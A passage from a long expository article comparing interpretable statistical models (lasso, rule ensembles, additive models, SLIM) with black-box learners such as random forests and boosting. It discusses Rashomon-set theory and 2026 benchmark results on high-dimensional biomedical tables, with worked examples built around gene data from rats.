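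The reported errors are root mean squared errors, and because the noise variance is 1, squaring them gives roughly the relative prediction error. With 500 observations, the black boxes predicted clearly better than the lasso, whose error was about 7.0, compared with 4.7 for the forest and 2.4 for CatBoost, the best booster. The lasso had almost no room to improve, because even the best linear equation would have an error of 6.9. Doubling the data to 1,000 observations left the lasso's error unchanged.

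CatBoost's error was below 2.8, the lowest a sum of curves could reach, so it must have captured some of the interaction as well as the curves. The forest's error was well above 2.8, so a small additive model fitted reasonably well would probably have beaten it, but Galvão and Moral didn't include one. All the black boxes used 100 trees.

Two of Galvão and Moral's other figures can't be right. They report a root mean squared error of 1.92 for ridge with 1,000 observations and for the elastic net with 500, both with a standard deviation of 1.08 across the ten data sets. No linear equation in these predictors can be expected to have an error below about 2.62. Mistakes in some of the runs are a more likely explanation than Galvão and Moral's, which is that linear methods can come close to black boxes.

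The study also recommends hybrid methods, which use the lasso or a similar method to choose predictors and then fit a black box to the chosen ones. These methods can miss a predictor with a U-shaped effect. The lasso cannot detect x₃, for example, because x₃ has no linear correlation with the outcome. With 1,000 observations, the lasso found exactly four of the five true predictors in every run, and the missing one was almost certainly x₃. The five black boxes found all five predictors. Any model built without x₃ has a relative prediction error of at least 3.2, no matter how flexible it is.

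Choosing predictors by their linear effects can therefore discard the ones that matter most to a curved model. The same problem affects uniLasso, which begins by fitting a straight line for each predictor, and the screening step in random GLM.

### Turning a forest into a few rules

Each branch of a tree is a rule. If a tree first splits the rats by whether gene A is above 2.1, and then splits those above 2.1 by whether gene B is above 0.7, one of its branches is the rule "A above 2.1 and B above 0.7." A forest contains thousands of such rules, and rule methods are designed to keep a handful of them.

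RuleFit, which Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published in 2008, turns every branch into a new yes-or-no predictor r(x), equal to 1 for observations that meet all of the rule's conditions and 0 for the others. It then fits

prediction = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ + c₁r₁(x) + … + cₘrₘ(x)

with a lasso penalty on all the weights except b₀. A fitted model for the rats might be

TRIM32 = 8.3 + 0.2 × C + 0.5 × [A above 2.1 and B above 0.7] − 0.3 × [D below 1.4],

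where each bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside is true. For a rat with A = 2.5, B = 0.9, C = 1 and D = 2, the prediction is 8.3 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 9.0. If gene B were 0.5 instead, the second rule condition would fail and the prediction would be 8.5.

Rules of this kind can express interactions exactly. For example, if two genes are each coded +1 when high and −1 when low, their product equals −1 + 2 × [both high] + 2 × [both low]. But RuleFit can only keep rules that its trees contain, and trees have trouble finding a pure product.

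The lasso step must also choose from many more candidates than before. A tree that sorts rats into four final groups has six branches, counting the intermediate ones, so 500 such trees yield 3,000 rules. Many are nearly identical, and with only 30 rats, the lasso's choice among them will change from sample to sample.

*Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes SIRUS, a later method designed for stability. SIRUS grows a forest whose cutoffs can only be certain quantiles of each predictor, so that the same rule turns up in many trees. It keeps the most frequent rules and drops any that the others make redundant. Each remaining rule predicts one average for observations that meet its conditions and another for those that don't, and a ridge regression with no negative weights combines these predictions. The default is ten rules with at most two conditions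 each.

SIRUS applies the idea of stability selection to rules and probably shares its weakness, which is that near-identical genes can keep each other from being selected.

Other methods combine rules differently. Node harvest predicts with a weighted average of the mean outcomes in the groups an observation belongs to. inTrees produces an ordered list of rules and predicts with the first one that fits the observation. Surrogate locally interpretable models (SLIM) use a small tree with a separate linear equation in each final group.

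SLIM suits cases where one predictor determines which others matter. In one of Mairhöfer and colleagues' simulations, the outcome depends on x₂, x₃ and x₄ if x₁ is 1, and on x₅, x₆ and x₇ if x₁ is −1. A tree with one split and two three-term equations describes this exactly, and SLIM predicted best in that simulation.

The linear terms in RuleFit and SLIM matter because trees represent sums badly. If five yes-or-no predictors each add their own amount to the outcome, a linear equation needs five weights, but a single tree may need 2⁵ = 32 final groups to cover every combination. With 30 rats, that is less than one rat per group on average. *A cautionary tale on fitting decision trees to data from additive models* (2021) proves a lower limit on the error of single trees when the true relationship is a sum of separate effects. A poor result for a single tree is therefore weak evidence against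 small models in general.

### What step-by-step fitting costs

Most of these methods build their models greedily, adding whatever helps most at each step. Yang, Le Bodic and Boley (2025), in *Gradient Boosting versus Mixed Integer Programming for Sparse Additive Modeling*, worked out how badly this approach can perform when a model is limited to k rules.

The proof uses a row of points whose outcomes alternate between roughly 1 and −1. With k = 2, there are three points, with outcomes of about 1, −1 and 1. Two rules fit them almost perfectly, one adding 1 for every point and the other subtracting 2 for the middle one. Boosting doesn't find these rules. A rule that covers all three points can only predict their average, ⅓, which reduces the total squared error by ⅓, while a rule that covers a single point reduces it by 1. Boosting therefore covers one point with its first rule and another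 with its second, leaving the third unexplained.

The outcomes have a mean square of about 1, so boosting leaves a training error of about ⅓ where the best two-rule model leaves almost none. In general there are 2k − 1 points and boosting fits k of them, so the gap is

(k − 1) / (2k − 1) = ½ − 1/(4k − 2).

This is 0.47 for ten rules and approaches one half as k grows. It is a lower bound on the worst case, so other data sets could be worse. The result holds even if boosting refits all the weights after each new rule.

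Yang and colleagues then compared boosting with an exact solver on 21 real data sets, using up to ten rules. On 12 of them, the gap in training error was at least 0.2 for some number of rules. On a salary data set with 30 observations and one predictor, for example, the error was 0.501 with two boosted rules and 0.144 with the two best rules, but both methods had reached 0.050 by ten rules. At ten rules, the gap was 0.022 or less on 13 of the 15 regression data sets. On the regression data set with the largest gap at ten rules, the error was 0.919 for boosting and 0.606 for the solver.

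Greedy fitting therefore reduces accuracy the most in models with only two or three rules, which are also the easiest to read. With more rules, later ones can correct earlier mistakes. An explainable boosting machine takes thousands of tiny steps and isn't limited to k terms, so the bound doesn't apply to it.

These are all training errors, and the gap may be smaller on new data, as it was between greedy and exact subset selection in the simulations of Hastie and colleagues. The data sets also have only 1 to 32 predictors, and the solver proved its answer optimal on only 11 of the 21. Still, the results show that a short rule list may be poor because the algorithm missed a better one of the same length.

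Another fix takes less computation than an exact search. *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles* (2024) changes boosting so that a candidate rule's score depends on what the rule adds to those already chosen. In the paper's example of five points, with outcomes proportional to about −1, 1, −3, 1 and 2, ordinary gradient boosting has a mean squared error of 1.5 on that scale and the new version has an error near zero.

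### Benchmarks on real tables

The broadest comparison of additive models with black boxes supports Rudin's side. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) tested seven kinds of additive model against seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 benchmark datasets. They tuned every method with cross-validation, with 68,500 model runs in total, and concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

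With the word "strict", the conclusion rules out only the claim that a readable model must always predict less accurately. Black boxes could still have been more accurate on some of the tables. The study judged interpretability by examining the models' plots, which doesn't show how many plots a person can use at once. Its tables are general-purpose benchmarks, very different from a dataset of 200 genes measured in 30 rats.

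*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) covered many more data sets, ranking nine interpretable regression methods on 137 real ones. It left out ensembles such as forests and ordinary boosted trees, so it shows which interpretable methods predict best but not how far they are behind a black box.

The explainable boosting machine ranked first. The next group contained three methods:

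- symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula built from operations such as multiplication and logarithms
- an additive model whose curves come from small neural networks
- a lasso on squares, products and, in some cases, cubic terms of the predictors

Decision trees, nearest neighbors, ordinary linear regression and the lasso were in the bottom group. Symbolic regression was not significantly worse than the explainable boosting machine in a direct comparison, even though its formulas stayed short.

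Curves and interactions therefore matter on ordinary regression datasets, and a forest that beats the lasso on one may do so because it can model them. The explainable boosting machine could use at most two pairwise interaction terms in this study, so most of its advantage over linear equations probably came from modeling curves.

The ranking depends on the number of predictors and the sample size. Larger numbers of predictors hurt the explainable boosting machine, the other additive model, the polynomial lasso and decision trees, while linear models and symbolic regression held up relatively well. Symbolic regression may have done so because it first narrowed the predictors to at most 12. It did especially well on small samples but fell behind on large ones, apparently because its bias toward short formulas kept it from using the extra data. When one predictor followed the outcome closely,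 all nine methods performed similarly. This may well apply to the rat data, where a single gene predicts TRIM32 well.

Billa and colleagues show the sizes of their data sets only in a chart, so it is hard to say how far the pattern extends. But additive models lose accuracy as the number of predictors grows, and a benchmark made up mostly of data sets with few predictors would not show this.

In a November 2026 study, Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 ways to replace a fitted random forest with a readable model, using 11 simulated problems and 67 real data sets. Most of the 12 methods learn from the forest's predictions instead of the real outcomes. For reference, the researchers also fitted an ordinary decision tree to the outcomes.

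On the 28 real regression data sets, SLIM had the best average rank for predicting the outcome, and its predictions were the closest to the forest's on 23 of them. Its lead over a plain linear equation was larger where the forest's lead was larger, which suggests that a few splits captured much of what the forest gained from curves and interactions. Where the forest had little advantage, the linear equation predicted about as well as SLIM and was easier to read.

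RuleFit and inTrees ranked worst for regression, but on the 39 classification data sets, inTrees ranked first and RuleFit second for predicting the true category. The regression ranking doesn't show RuleFit at its best, because the team limited it to about nine rule conditions and linear terms in total and didn't tune any method to the data. In the simulations, by comparison, the linear equation had up to 77 coefficients and node harvest up to 103 conditions. SLIM's complexity count includes its splits but not the coefficients in its final groups, so the count understates SLIM's length.

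The simulations also tested whether the small models used the right predictors. In one simulation with 8 real predictors and 92 useless ones, node harvest typically used seven of the real ones, SIRUS six and RuleFit five, and none of them used a useless one. The linear equation used all eight, but also about 22 useless ones. The rule methods did better on this measure, although there were 5,000 observations to learn from.

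The ranking doesn't include the forest, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by replacing the forest with a simpler model. The forest was also coarse, since every final group had to contain about a tenth of the observations, and a finer forest might have been harder to match. The regression data sets had 2 to 360 predictors, and none had more predictors than observations. The methods may also be harder to use now, because CRAN, the main library of R packages, removed node harvest in 2022 and both inTrees and SIRUS in January 2026 after nobody fixed problems with the packages.

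SLIM gives each group of observations its own equation, while the method in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, October 2026) gives one to every observation. It fits one elastic net to the predictions of a tabular foundation model for the whole data set. For each new case, it uses the foundation model to find similar training cases and fits a second elastic net to the first one's errors on those cases. The sum of the two is a linear equation specific to that case.

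In 386 tests on classification data, this method was on average 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model TabICLv2, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them. A reader can check exactly how each predictor contributed to one prediction. But the method produces a separate equation for each case, so a geneticist with 90 new rats would get 90 equations rather than one for the whole data set. The coefficients also don't show why the foundation model treated certain cases as similar.

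## Noisy data and the existence of many equally accurate models

Very different methods often predict about equally well on the same dataset. Rudin saw this on the power-grid data, and additive models were about as accurate as black boxes on many benchmarks. She and two colleagues at Duke University, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr, have a theory about why. If it is right, there is often good reason, even before searching, to expect that an accurate simple model exists.

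### The Rashomon set

Breiman gave the name "Rashomon effect" to data that many different models fit about equally well, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four people describe the same crime in conflicting ways. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, defined a way to measure it. Choose a class of models, such as all decision trees with up to seven levels of questions, and a margin θ. The Rashomon set contains every model in the class with

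training error ≤ (lowest training error in the class) + θ.

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that falls in the set. If 500 of the 100,000 trees in a class are within the margin, the ratio is 0.5%.

The true Rashomon set uses expected error on new data instead of training error. This version matters for prediction, but nobody can compute it because it depends on the unknown process that generates the data.

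### When a large set contains a simple model

Suppose a complex class contains a simpler one. The complex class might be all linear equations, and the simpler one those with a few whole-number weights. Assume that at least one simple model is in the true Rashomon set of the complex class, with margin γ. Then, with probability at least 1 − ε, the training error of the best simple model lies between

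L* − b √[(log S + log(2/ε)) / 2n] and L* + γ + b √[log(1/ε) / 2n],

where L* is the lowest expected error in the complex class, b is the largest possible loss on one observation, and S is the number of simple models. If n is large, someone who searches only the simple class therefore gives up little more than γ. Everything depends on the assumption, which Semenova and colleagues call "unverifiable."

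They argue that it often holds when the Rashomon set is large. If the simple class were a random sample of the complex one and the ratio were 1%, about 460 simple models would give a 99% chance of including a good one. Nobody chooses simple models at random, as they acknowledge, and the ratios they later measured are far too small for this argument. They count 10⁻³⁷% as large, and at that ratio a random sample would need more than 10³⁹ models. (A table in their paper sets much easier requirements, such as a ratio of about 5 × 10⁻⁸% for 100,000 simple models. Their own formula gives about 0.005%.)

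Their other argument is more realistic. Suppose every model in the Rashomon set has a simple model whose predictions are within a distance δ of its own, and that small changes in predictions cause only small changes in loss. Then there are at least as many accurate simple models as there are non-overlapping balls of radius δ that fit in the Rashomon set, because each ball contains a simple model. Squared error meets the condition on the loss as long as outcomes and predictions stay within a fixed range, so this theorem can cover regression.

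The doubtful assumption is that simple models can closely approximate complex ones. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, defend it by pointing out that a single tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees, but that tree has to be deeper and may be too big to read.

Close approximation is also harder with many predictors. Semenova and colleagues cite a result for approximating smooth functions of d predictors with N constant pieces on a fixed grid, where the error bound is proportional to N^(−1/d). Halving the bound takes eight times as many pieces with three predictors and about 10⁶⁰ times as many with 200. A short equation can still come close if only a few genes matter or if the genes are strongly correlated, but applying the theorem then requires assuming something the geneticist wanted to find out.

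### The evidence from 52 data sets

Semenova and colleagues tested the theory on 38 classification and 14 regression data sets from a public repository. For classification, they estimated Rashomon ratios by sampling 250,000 trees at a time, with a margin of five percentage points. They also ran logistic regression, a single tree, a support vector machine, a random forest and boosted trees. Whenever the ratio was large, the accuracies of the five methods were within about five points of one another, and the methods did about as well on new data as on the training data. When the ratio was small, their accuracies were sometimes similar and sometimes very different.

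Five points is a wide margin for deciding whether simple models predict worse. It would count Breiman's forest and his one-variable model as tied on the hepatitis data, although the forest was 3.4 points more accurate.

In all 52 data sets, the training error first fell as the model class grew, while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or rose. Then the error leveled off and the ratio dropped sharply, because the number of bad models grew faster than the number of good ones. The turning point, called the Rashomon elbow, marks the simplest class that fits about as well as the larger ones. In the reported experiments, choosing this class never led to worse results on new data than choosing another.

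The regression tests were much narrower. The team reduced each data set to its first three principal components and fitted polynomials of degree one to eight, so they didn't test problems with many predictors. Most of the classification data sets had 15 to 25 features.

### Noise in a two-predictor regression

In the earlier example, x₁ and x₂ each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.95. The outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect of its own. The best equation that uses only x₂ is 0.95x₂. It leaves 1 − 0.95² = 0.0975 of the signal variance unexplained, so its expected squared error is the noise variance plus 0.0975.

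| Noise variance | Error using x₁ | Error using x₂ | Increase in error | Variance explained by x₁ | Variance explained by x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1075 | 975% | 99% | 89% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.0975 | 9.75% | 50% | 45% |
| 9 | 9 | 9.0975 | 1.1% | 10% | 9% |

If "nearly as good" means within 5% of the lowest error, x₂ alone qualifies once the noise variance exceeds 1.95. Many combinations of x₁ and x₂ also qualify. The coefficient pairs (a, b) for which the error of ax₁ + bx₂ is within m of the lowest fill an ellipse with area πm/√(1 − 0.95²). With a 5% margin, that area is 0.50 at a noise variance of 1 and 4.5 at a noise variance of 9.

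The Rashomon set grows only because the margin grows. Noise in the outcome adds the same amount to every equation's expected error, so the gaps between equations don't change. If the margin were fixed at 0.05, the area would be 0.50 at every noise level. Semenova and colleagues point out that, for a given margin, the size of the Rashomon set in ridge regression doesn't depend on the outcomes. In their regression experiments, they set the margin at a tenth of the lowest training error, so noisier data got a wider margin.

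Using x₂ loses the same 9.75% of the signal in every row of the table. Someone who predicts noisy outcomes one at a time may reasonably ignore a 1.1% rise in error. An investor would not ignore the corresponding fall in explained variance from 10% to 9%, because explaining 2% of the variance in returns would be huge.

### How noise leads analysts to simpler models

Noise also changes how people fit models. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes this process in four steps.

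1. Noise makes a model's loss more variable. If a classifier is wrong 10% of the time and chance then flips 20% of the labels, it is wrong 26% of the time, and the variance of its loss rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. A more variable loss allows a wider gap between training error and error on new data. The main term in their bound on the gap is √[(2v/n) log(R/δ)], where v is the largest variance of the loss among the models in the true Rashomon set, R is the number of those models, and 1 − δ is the probability that the bound holds.
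3. The analyst notices the gap in cross-validation and restricts the model. On four real data sets, the tree depth that cross-validation chose fell as the team flipped more labels.
4. A larger share of the models in the smaller class is nearly optimal. Across 19 data sets, the ratio fell as trees grew from one level to seven or as linear classifiers grew from one variable to four.

If a large share of a class predicts well, they argue, some even simpler model probably does too.

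Most of this work concerns classification, where noise brings models' error rates closer together. Flipping 20% of the labels at random turns error rates of 10% and 15% into 26% and 29%, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. In an experiment on 12 data sets with up to a quarter of the labels flipped, the number of nearly optimal trees rose on average. Noise in a numerical outcome does not narrow the gap between models' squared errors in this way.

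The main regression theorem in the 2023 paper covers ridge regression with noise in the predictors. If each predictor gets independent noise of variance λ, the expected squared error of an equation on the training data becomes

original squared error + λ (β₁² + … + βₚ²).

The added term is a ridge penalty, so noisier predictors lead to stronger shrinkage, which Semenova and colleagues proved raises the Rashomon ratio. An appendix extends the first two steps to squared error. In their limitations section, they acknowledge that the evidence linking noise to larger Rashomon sets is mostly experimental.

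The "simpler" class in the ridge theorem has smaller weights, not fewer predictors. Noise is a good reason to constrain a model, but a constrained model can still use many predictors, as a ridge equation with 200 small weights does. In Shen and Xiu's simulations with very weak signals, for example, ridge did better than the lasso even though the true model was sparse.

### Rudin's case against Breiman

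Breiman believed both that many models fit most data about equally well and that accuracy usually requires complexity. Rudin argues that these beliefs conflict, and that Breiman missed the conflict because he was thinking only of linear equations and the trees his own algorithm produced.

A linear equation predicts that the risk of reoffending changes by the same amount with every year of age, but the actual risk falls and then levels off. An additive model can fit that curve. Rudin and colleagues report that Breiman's algorithm rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many reruns on resampled data, so a small accurate tree may exist even when the usual software fails to find one.

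They illustrate this with data from the credit-scoring company FICO, which have 23 features and record whether borrowers defaulted. A random forest was right 69.7% of the time, boosted trees 72.3%, logistic regression 73.1% and a readable two-layer additive model 73.8%, with a spread of about two points across test sets. An optimized tree with seven final groups was right about 72% of the time. On these data, even Breiman's kind of simple model, logistic regression, was about as accurate as the black boxes.

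Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at the same company, had told Breiman something similar in 2001. He said that all his models with 27 to 36 characteristics performed equally well on test data, and that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that this case was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm, at least for tabular data with noisy outcomes.

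The Rashomon effect may be weaker when outcomes are nearly deterministic. Rudin and colleagues note that tiny Rashomon sets are easy to construct by letting a complicated function determine the outcome without noise. A fitted forest's predictions also contain no noise, so copying them with a small, readable model will usually reduce accuracy, even where a small model fitted to the real outcomes would do as well as the forest. Mairhöfer and colleagues tested 12 methods, most of which learn from the forest's predictions.

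A simple model can still be accurate when noise is low. For example, Friedman's test function has very little noise, and five curves plus one pairwise interaction term fit it exactly.

### Ties that averaging can break

A large Rashomon set is also a reason to average models. Cui and Yang (2026), in *Model Selection and Averaging*, compare the best single model with the best average in a sequence of linear regressions, each with one more predictor than the last.

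Suppose a dataset has 100 observations and 21 uncorrelated predictors. The first predictor has a strong effect, and each of the other 20 contributes 1/100 of the noise variance to the signal. Estimating each predictor's weight also adds 1/100 of the noise variance to the prediction error. For an equation with the first m predictors, estimation therefore adds m/100 and the omitted predictors add (21 − m)/100. The total is 21/100 for every m from 1 to 21, so all 21 equations have a prediction error of 1.21 times the noise variance (measured at the same predictor values). The one-predictor equation is as accurate as any of the others, as Rudin's argument would lead us to expect.

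Averaging the shortest equation with the longest gives each doubtful predictor half its least-squares weight. Each one then adds to the error a quarter of 1/100 from the missed signal and the same amount from estimation. The total is 1/100 + 20 × 0.5/100 = 0.11, and the error falls to 1.11.

Cui and Yang proved that the best average can remove at most half of the best single model's excess error. The gain is large when much of that excess comes from predictors whose inclusion roughly breaks even, and it vanishes when nearly all of it comes from predictors that are far stronger or far weaker. They also showed that the number of near-tied models, scaled by the excess error, gives a lower bound on the gain. An average can therefore be more accurate than both a short equation and a long one when the two appear equally accurate because of such ties.

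Suitable shrinkage would produce the same equation without averaging, but the equation would still need all 21 predictors. Rudin's conclusion holds among the separate least-squares equations but fails when the comparison includes shrunken or averaged ones. Cui and Yang's theory requires at least as many observations as predictors, so it doesn't provide a figure for the rat data.

### A simple model that exists but stays hidden

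With 30 rats and 200 genes, the Rashomon set of least squares is infinite, and most of the equations in it predict new rats badly. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) separates two causes of the Rashomon effect: randomness in outcomes that no amount of data can remove, and the difficulty of learning from a limited sample. With 30 rats, the small sample is enough to cause the effect even if the outcome has no noise.

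The theorem about simple models gives little reassurance here. If we generously count each of the 22 quadrillion subsets of ten genes as a single model with fixed weights and set ε to 0.05, the square-root term in the lower limit is √(41.3/60) = 0.83. The best ten-gene equation's training error could be below the best achievable error by 83% of the largest possible loss. Reducing that gap to 10% would require about 2,100 rats.

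Noise also makes the search harder. Suppose only one of 200 independent predictors affects the outcome, with an effect of 1. With 30 observations and a noise variance of 1, that predictor has the strongest sample correlation with the outcome about nine times in ten. With a noise variance of 9, it has the strongest correlation only about one time in eight.

In that noisier case, an equation with the right predictor and weight has a relative prediction error of 1, while always predicting the mean has an error of 1.11. A useless predictor with a sample correlation of 0.5 would get a weight of about 1.6 and have an error of about 1.39. So although an accurate one-predictor model exists, the obvious search usually returns one that predicts worse than the mean. A black box would also predict poorly, so a forest and a short equation may have similar errors only because both have failed.

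Correlated predictors make the problem easier. With x₁ and x₂ from the earlier example, 30 observations and a noise variance of 9, x₂ looks better than x₁ about 39% of the time, but choosing it raises the error by only 1.1%. Estimating the single weight raises the error more, by about 3.3%. When genes are correlated, many short lists of them predict nearly as well as the best one, so a search doesn't need to find the best. For gene data, this seems a stronger reason than noise to expect a short, accurate equation.

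Noise alone doesn't make all methods equally accurate. In the 2026 simulation by Christidis and colleagues, half of the outcome's variance was noise, but the lasso's error was still 11% higher than SplitReg's.

Semenova and colleagues suggest guessing whether a Rashomon set is large by running several kinds of algorithm and seeing whether they perform similarly, which takes little computation. The rat data show how this can mislead. The lasso, the elastic net and the forest all had errors between 0.63 and 0.67, as if accuracy had reached its limit, yet five split equations reached 0.45 with only 28 genes. An accurate and fairly short model did exist, as the theory would predict, but the similar errors of the standard methods gave no sign of how much improvement was still possible.

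### Listing every near-best subset

If a search can't reliably identify the best short model, one response is to list all the good ones. Most of this work is on decision trees. In *ArborEnum*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present the first algorithm that finds every near-optimal tree without first converting continuous measurements to yes-or-no questions. *Largest Rashomon sets of decision trees for robust contextual optimization* (2026) defines sets of near-optimal regression trees under squared error, with a maximum depth and a minimum number of observations per leaf.

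For sparse equations, *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all subsets of at most k predictors with

lowest loss using that subset ≤ (1 + ε) × lowest loss using any such subset,

where the loss includes a ridge penalty. The algorithm is a version of the branching search that Bertsimas and colleagues used, but it discards a group of subsets only when no member can come within the margin. At the end it therefore has a complete list with a proof that nothing is missing. If the list would be too long, the user can ask for only the best few subsets.

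A geneticist would learn more about which genes can replace each other from a complete list of equally accurate models than from the split equations of Christidis and colleagues, which are only a few of the possibilities.

The list still ranks subsets by how well they fit the observed rats. *Is Model Instability just Noise to be Tolerated* (2026) warns that when the Rashomon ratio is large, the selected model reflects random variation in the data rather than a stable signal. The list would include some subsets by luck and miss some that predict well on new rats. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) guarantees recovery of the true Rashomon set when the loss is bounded, using a wider margin on the training data. The guarantee depends on the sample size and the number of models considered. With 30 rats and 22 quadrillion ten-gene subsets, a margin wide enough for the guarantee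 to hold would probably admit far more subsets than anyone could read.

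## What comparisons on real high-dimensional data find

On the single data set of 120 rats, five short equations predicted as well as an ensemble of 100 random ones, and a forest did no better than the lasso. The benchmarks of additive and rule models cover many more data sets, but few of their tables, if any, have more predictors than observations. Several 2026 comparisons come closer to the case of 200 genes and 30 rats because they include real tables with thousands of predictors and sometimes fewer than 100 observations.

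### Ninety-four biomedical tables

Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026), in *TabBioMed*, tested 23 models on 94 public biomedical data sets. They contain hospital records, genetic variants, gene and protein readings, and numerical descriptions of drug molecules. Each data set has 50 to 226,342 observations and 3 to 39,969 predictors. Two models can only predict categories, so the main ranking covers the other 21.

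The team tuned nearly all the models on each data set by comparing the default settings with up to 100 randomly drawn alternatives. It kept the settings that did best on validation data and measured the result on test data. Each search could take up to six hours, or two hours per fold where the team used cross-validation.

Tuning improved XGBoost's test result on 79 of the 94 data sets and the random forest's on 61. Both were largely untuned in the comparisons of split ensembles, so they probably performed worse there than they could have.

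Longer searches can reduce test accuracy, though, because validation data are noisy. When the team extended the search from 25 settings to 100, the settings chosen for LightGBM, another boosting program, did better on validation data but worse on test data for 38 of 94 data sets. The same happened with the lasso, which has fewer hyperparameters to tune, on 18 of 93.

The table shows the mean rank and normalized score for some of the 21 models. The mean rank is a model's average place among all 21 across all the data sets, so lower is better. The normalized score is scaled so that the worst model on each data set gets 0 and the best gets 1.

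| Model | Mean rank | Mean normalized score | Median normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (tabular foundation model) | 8.0 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| CatBoost | 9.1 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| LightGBM | 10.0 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| XGBoost | 10.5 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Elastic net | 10.9 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Ridge | 11.2 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Lasso | 11.4 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Random forest | 11.6 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Linear model without a penalty | 15.2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
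| Single decision tree | 18.8 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

TabICLv2 had the best mean rank of all. It is a tabular foundation model, which is as much a black box as a forest. It takes the training table and the new cases together as input and outputs predictions without first fitting anything to the table.

The single tree came last by a wide margin, which supports Breiman's contrast between forests and single trees. But the tree represents simple models in general poorly. The three penalized linear models ranked about level with the forest, seven or eight places ahead of the tree. They also ranked about four places ahead of the unpenalized linear model, which shows how much shrinkage contributes to a linear model's accuracy.

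The lasso, which can drop predictors, ranked only 0.2 places behind ridge, which keeps them all. If dropping predictors had made predictions much less accurate on these tables, the gap should have been larger. However, a lasso tuned for accuracy may drop very few of them.

Boosting ranked higher than the linear models on average, with CatBoost almost two places ahead of the elastic net. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues found no significant difference between any two of the ten models with the best mean ranks, a group that includes CatBoost and LightGBM but none of the linear models.

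### More predictors than observations

Going by the sizes the team lists, only 31 of the 94 tables have more predictors than observations, as the rat data do.

Linear models do relatively better on tables with many predictors per observation. The team grouped seven methods as classical baselines: the lasso, ridge, the elastic net, the linear model without a penalty, nearest neighbors and two support vector machines. The best score in this group had a moderate rank correlation of 0.435 with the ratio of predictors to observations. The lead of the foundation models over the classical baselines shrank as the ratio rose, with a correlation of −0.404.

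The team also sorted the data sets into three groups by size and correlation. In one group of 29 data sets, with a median of 366 observations and 13,242 predictors, the best foundation model led the best classical baseline by 0.027 on the normalized scale and led the best tree-based model by 0.020. The trees' average lead over the classical baselines was therefore only about 0.007. In another group of 48 data sets, with a median of 6,465 observations and 588 predictors, the foundation models led the classical baselines by 0.136, five times their lead in the first group.

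A likely reason is that flexible models need thousands of observations to learn curves and interactions. With a few hundred observations and 13,000 predictors, a linear model with appropriate shrinkage captures most of what any method could learn from the data.

These comparisons use the model with the best test score in each family. Someone with a new data set has to pick a method before seeing test results, so their predictions will usually be less accurate.

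A third analysis seems to point the other way. When the team grouped data sets only by number of predictors, neural networks and boosted trees did well on the 32 with the most, which have at least 3,312 each. The team compared methods using Elo ratings, as in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. The neural network RealMLP was rated 1,147.5, CatBoost 1,146.8 and the forest 1,000. On the usual chess scale, a lead of 147 points corresponds to winning about 70% of the time.

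The two findings are compatible because many tables with a lot of predictors also have a lot of observations. The widest single-cell table, for example, has 22,000 genes and 100,000 cells. A neural network can learn a great deal from 100,000 cells, and the lasso can also choose among genes much more easily with that many. Linear models have the advantage when observations are scarce relative to predictors.

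The benchmark's nine gene-expression tables have 50 to 1,892 observations and at least 3,312 genes. Foundation models did best on these tables, and the elastic net, ridge and a support vector machine were the strongest classical baselines.

All nine of those tasks are classification, as are 78 of the 94 in the benchmark. Of the other 16, 12 ask for one number and four ask for two or three numbers at once. Only four of the 16 have more predictors than observations:

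- the solubility of 1,128 molecules, from 1,563 yes-or-no features of their structure
- the roasting time of 72 samples of hazelnut paste, from 380 mass-spectrometer readings
- the latitude and longitude of the places that 3,309 people's DNA samples represent, from 39,969 genetic variants
- three summary measures of ancestry for 2,609 people, from 34,635 genetic variants

The hazelnut task is closest in size to the rat data. In four of the 12 single-number tasks, the outcome is a quantity that chemists calculated from quantum theory rather than measured, such as an energy level of a small molecule. These outcomes contain almost no random noise, so Rudin's argument about noisy data does not cover them.

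Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues compare their rankings with those of TabArena, a benchmark of general-purpose tables, and look at the 12 regression tasks separately. The comparison covers the 13 models tested in both benchmarks, which do not include the lasso, ridge or the elastic net. RealMLP and two foundation models, TabICLv2 and TabDPT, were among the five best regression models in both. The rank correlation between the benchmarks was 0.92 overall but only 0.56 for regression. Their overall ranking is therefore mostly evidence about classification, and weak evidence about how a lasso compares with a forest when the outcome is a number.

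### Drug response from 20,000 genes

Bohl and colleagues provide better evidence on regression. They built GeneICL, a tabular foundation model for gene readings, and trained it on artificial tables. A generator trained on about 548,000 real samples produced the gene readings in these tables, and the outcomes were random functions of those readings. The team then compared GeneICL with other methods on 80 real tasks, including 25 regression tasks.

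In 21 of the 25 regression tasks, the outcome to predict is how strongly a drug affects a sample of cells. The other four outcomes are the growth rate of breast tumors, the length of the protective ends of chromosomes, the amount of cancer remaining after treatment, and the number of days patients with severe COVID-19 spent out of the hospital. The typical task has 491 samples, each with readings for 20,021 genes.

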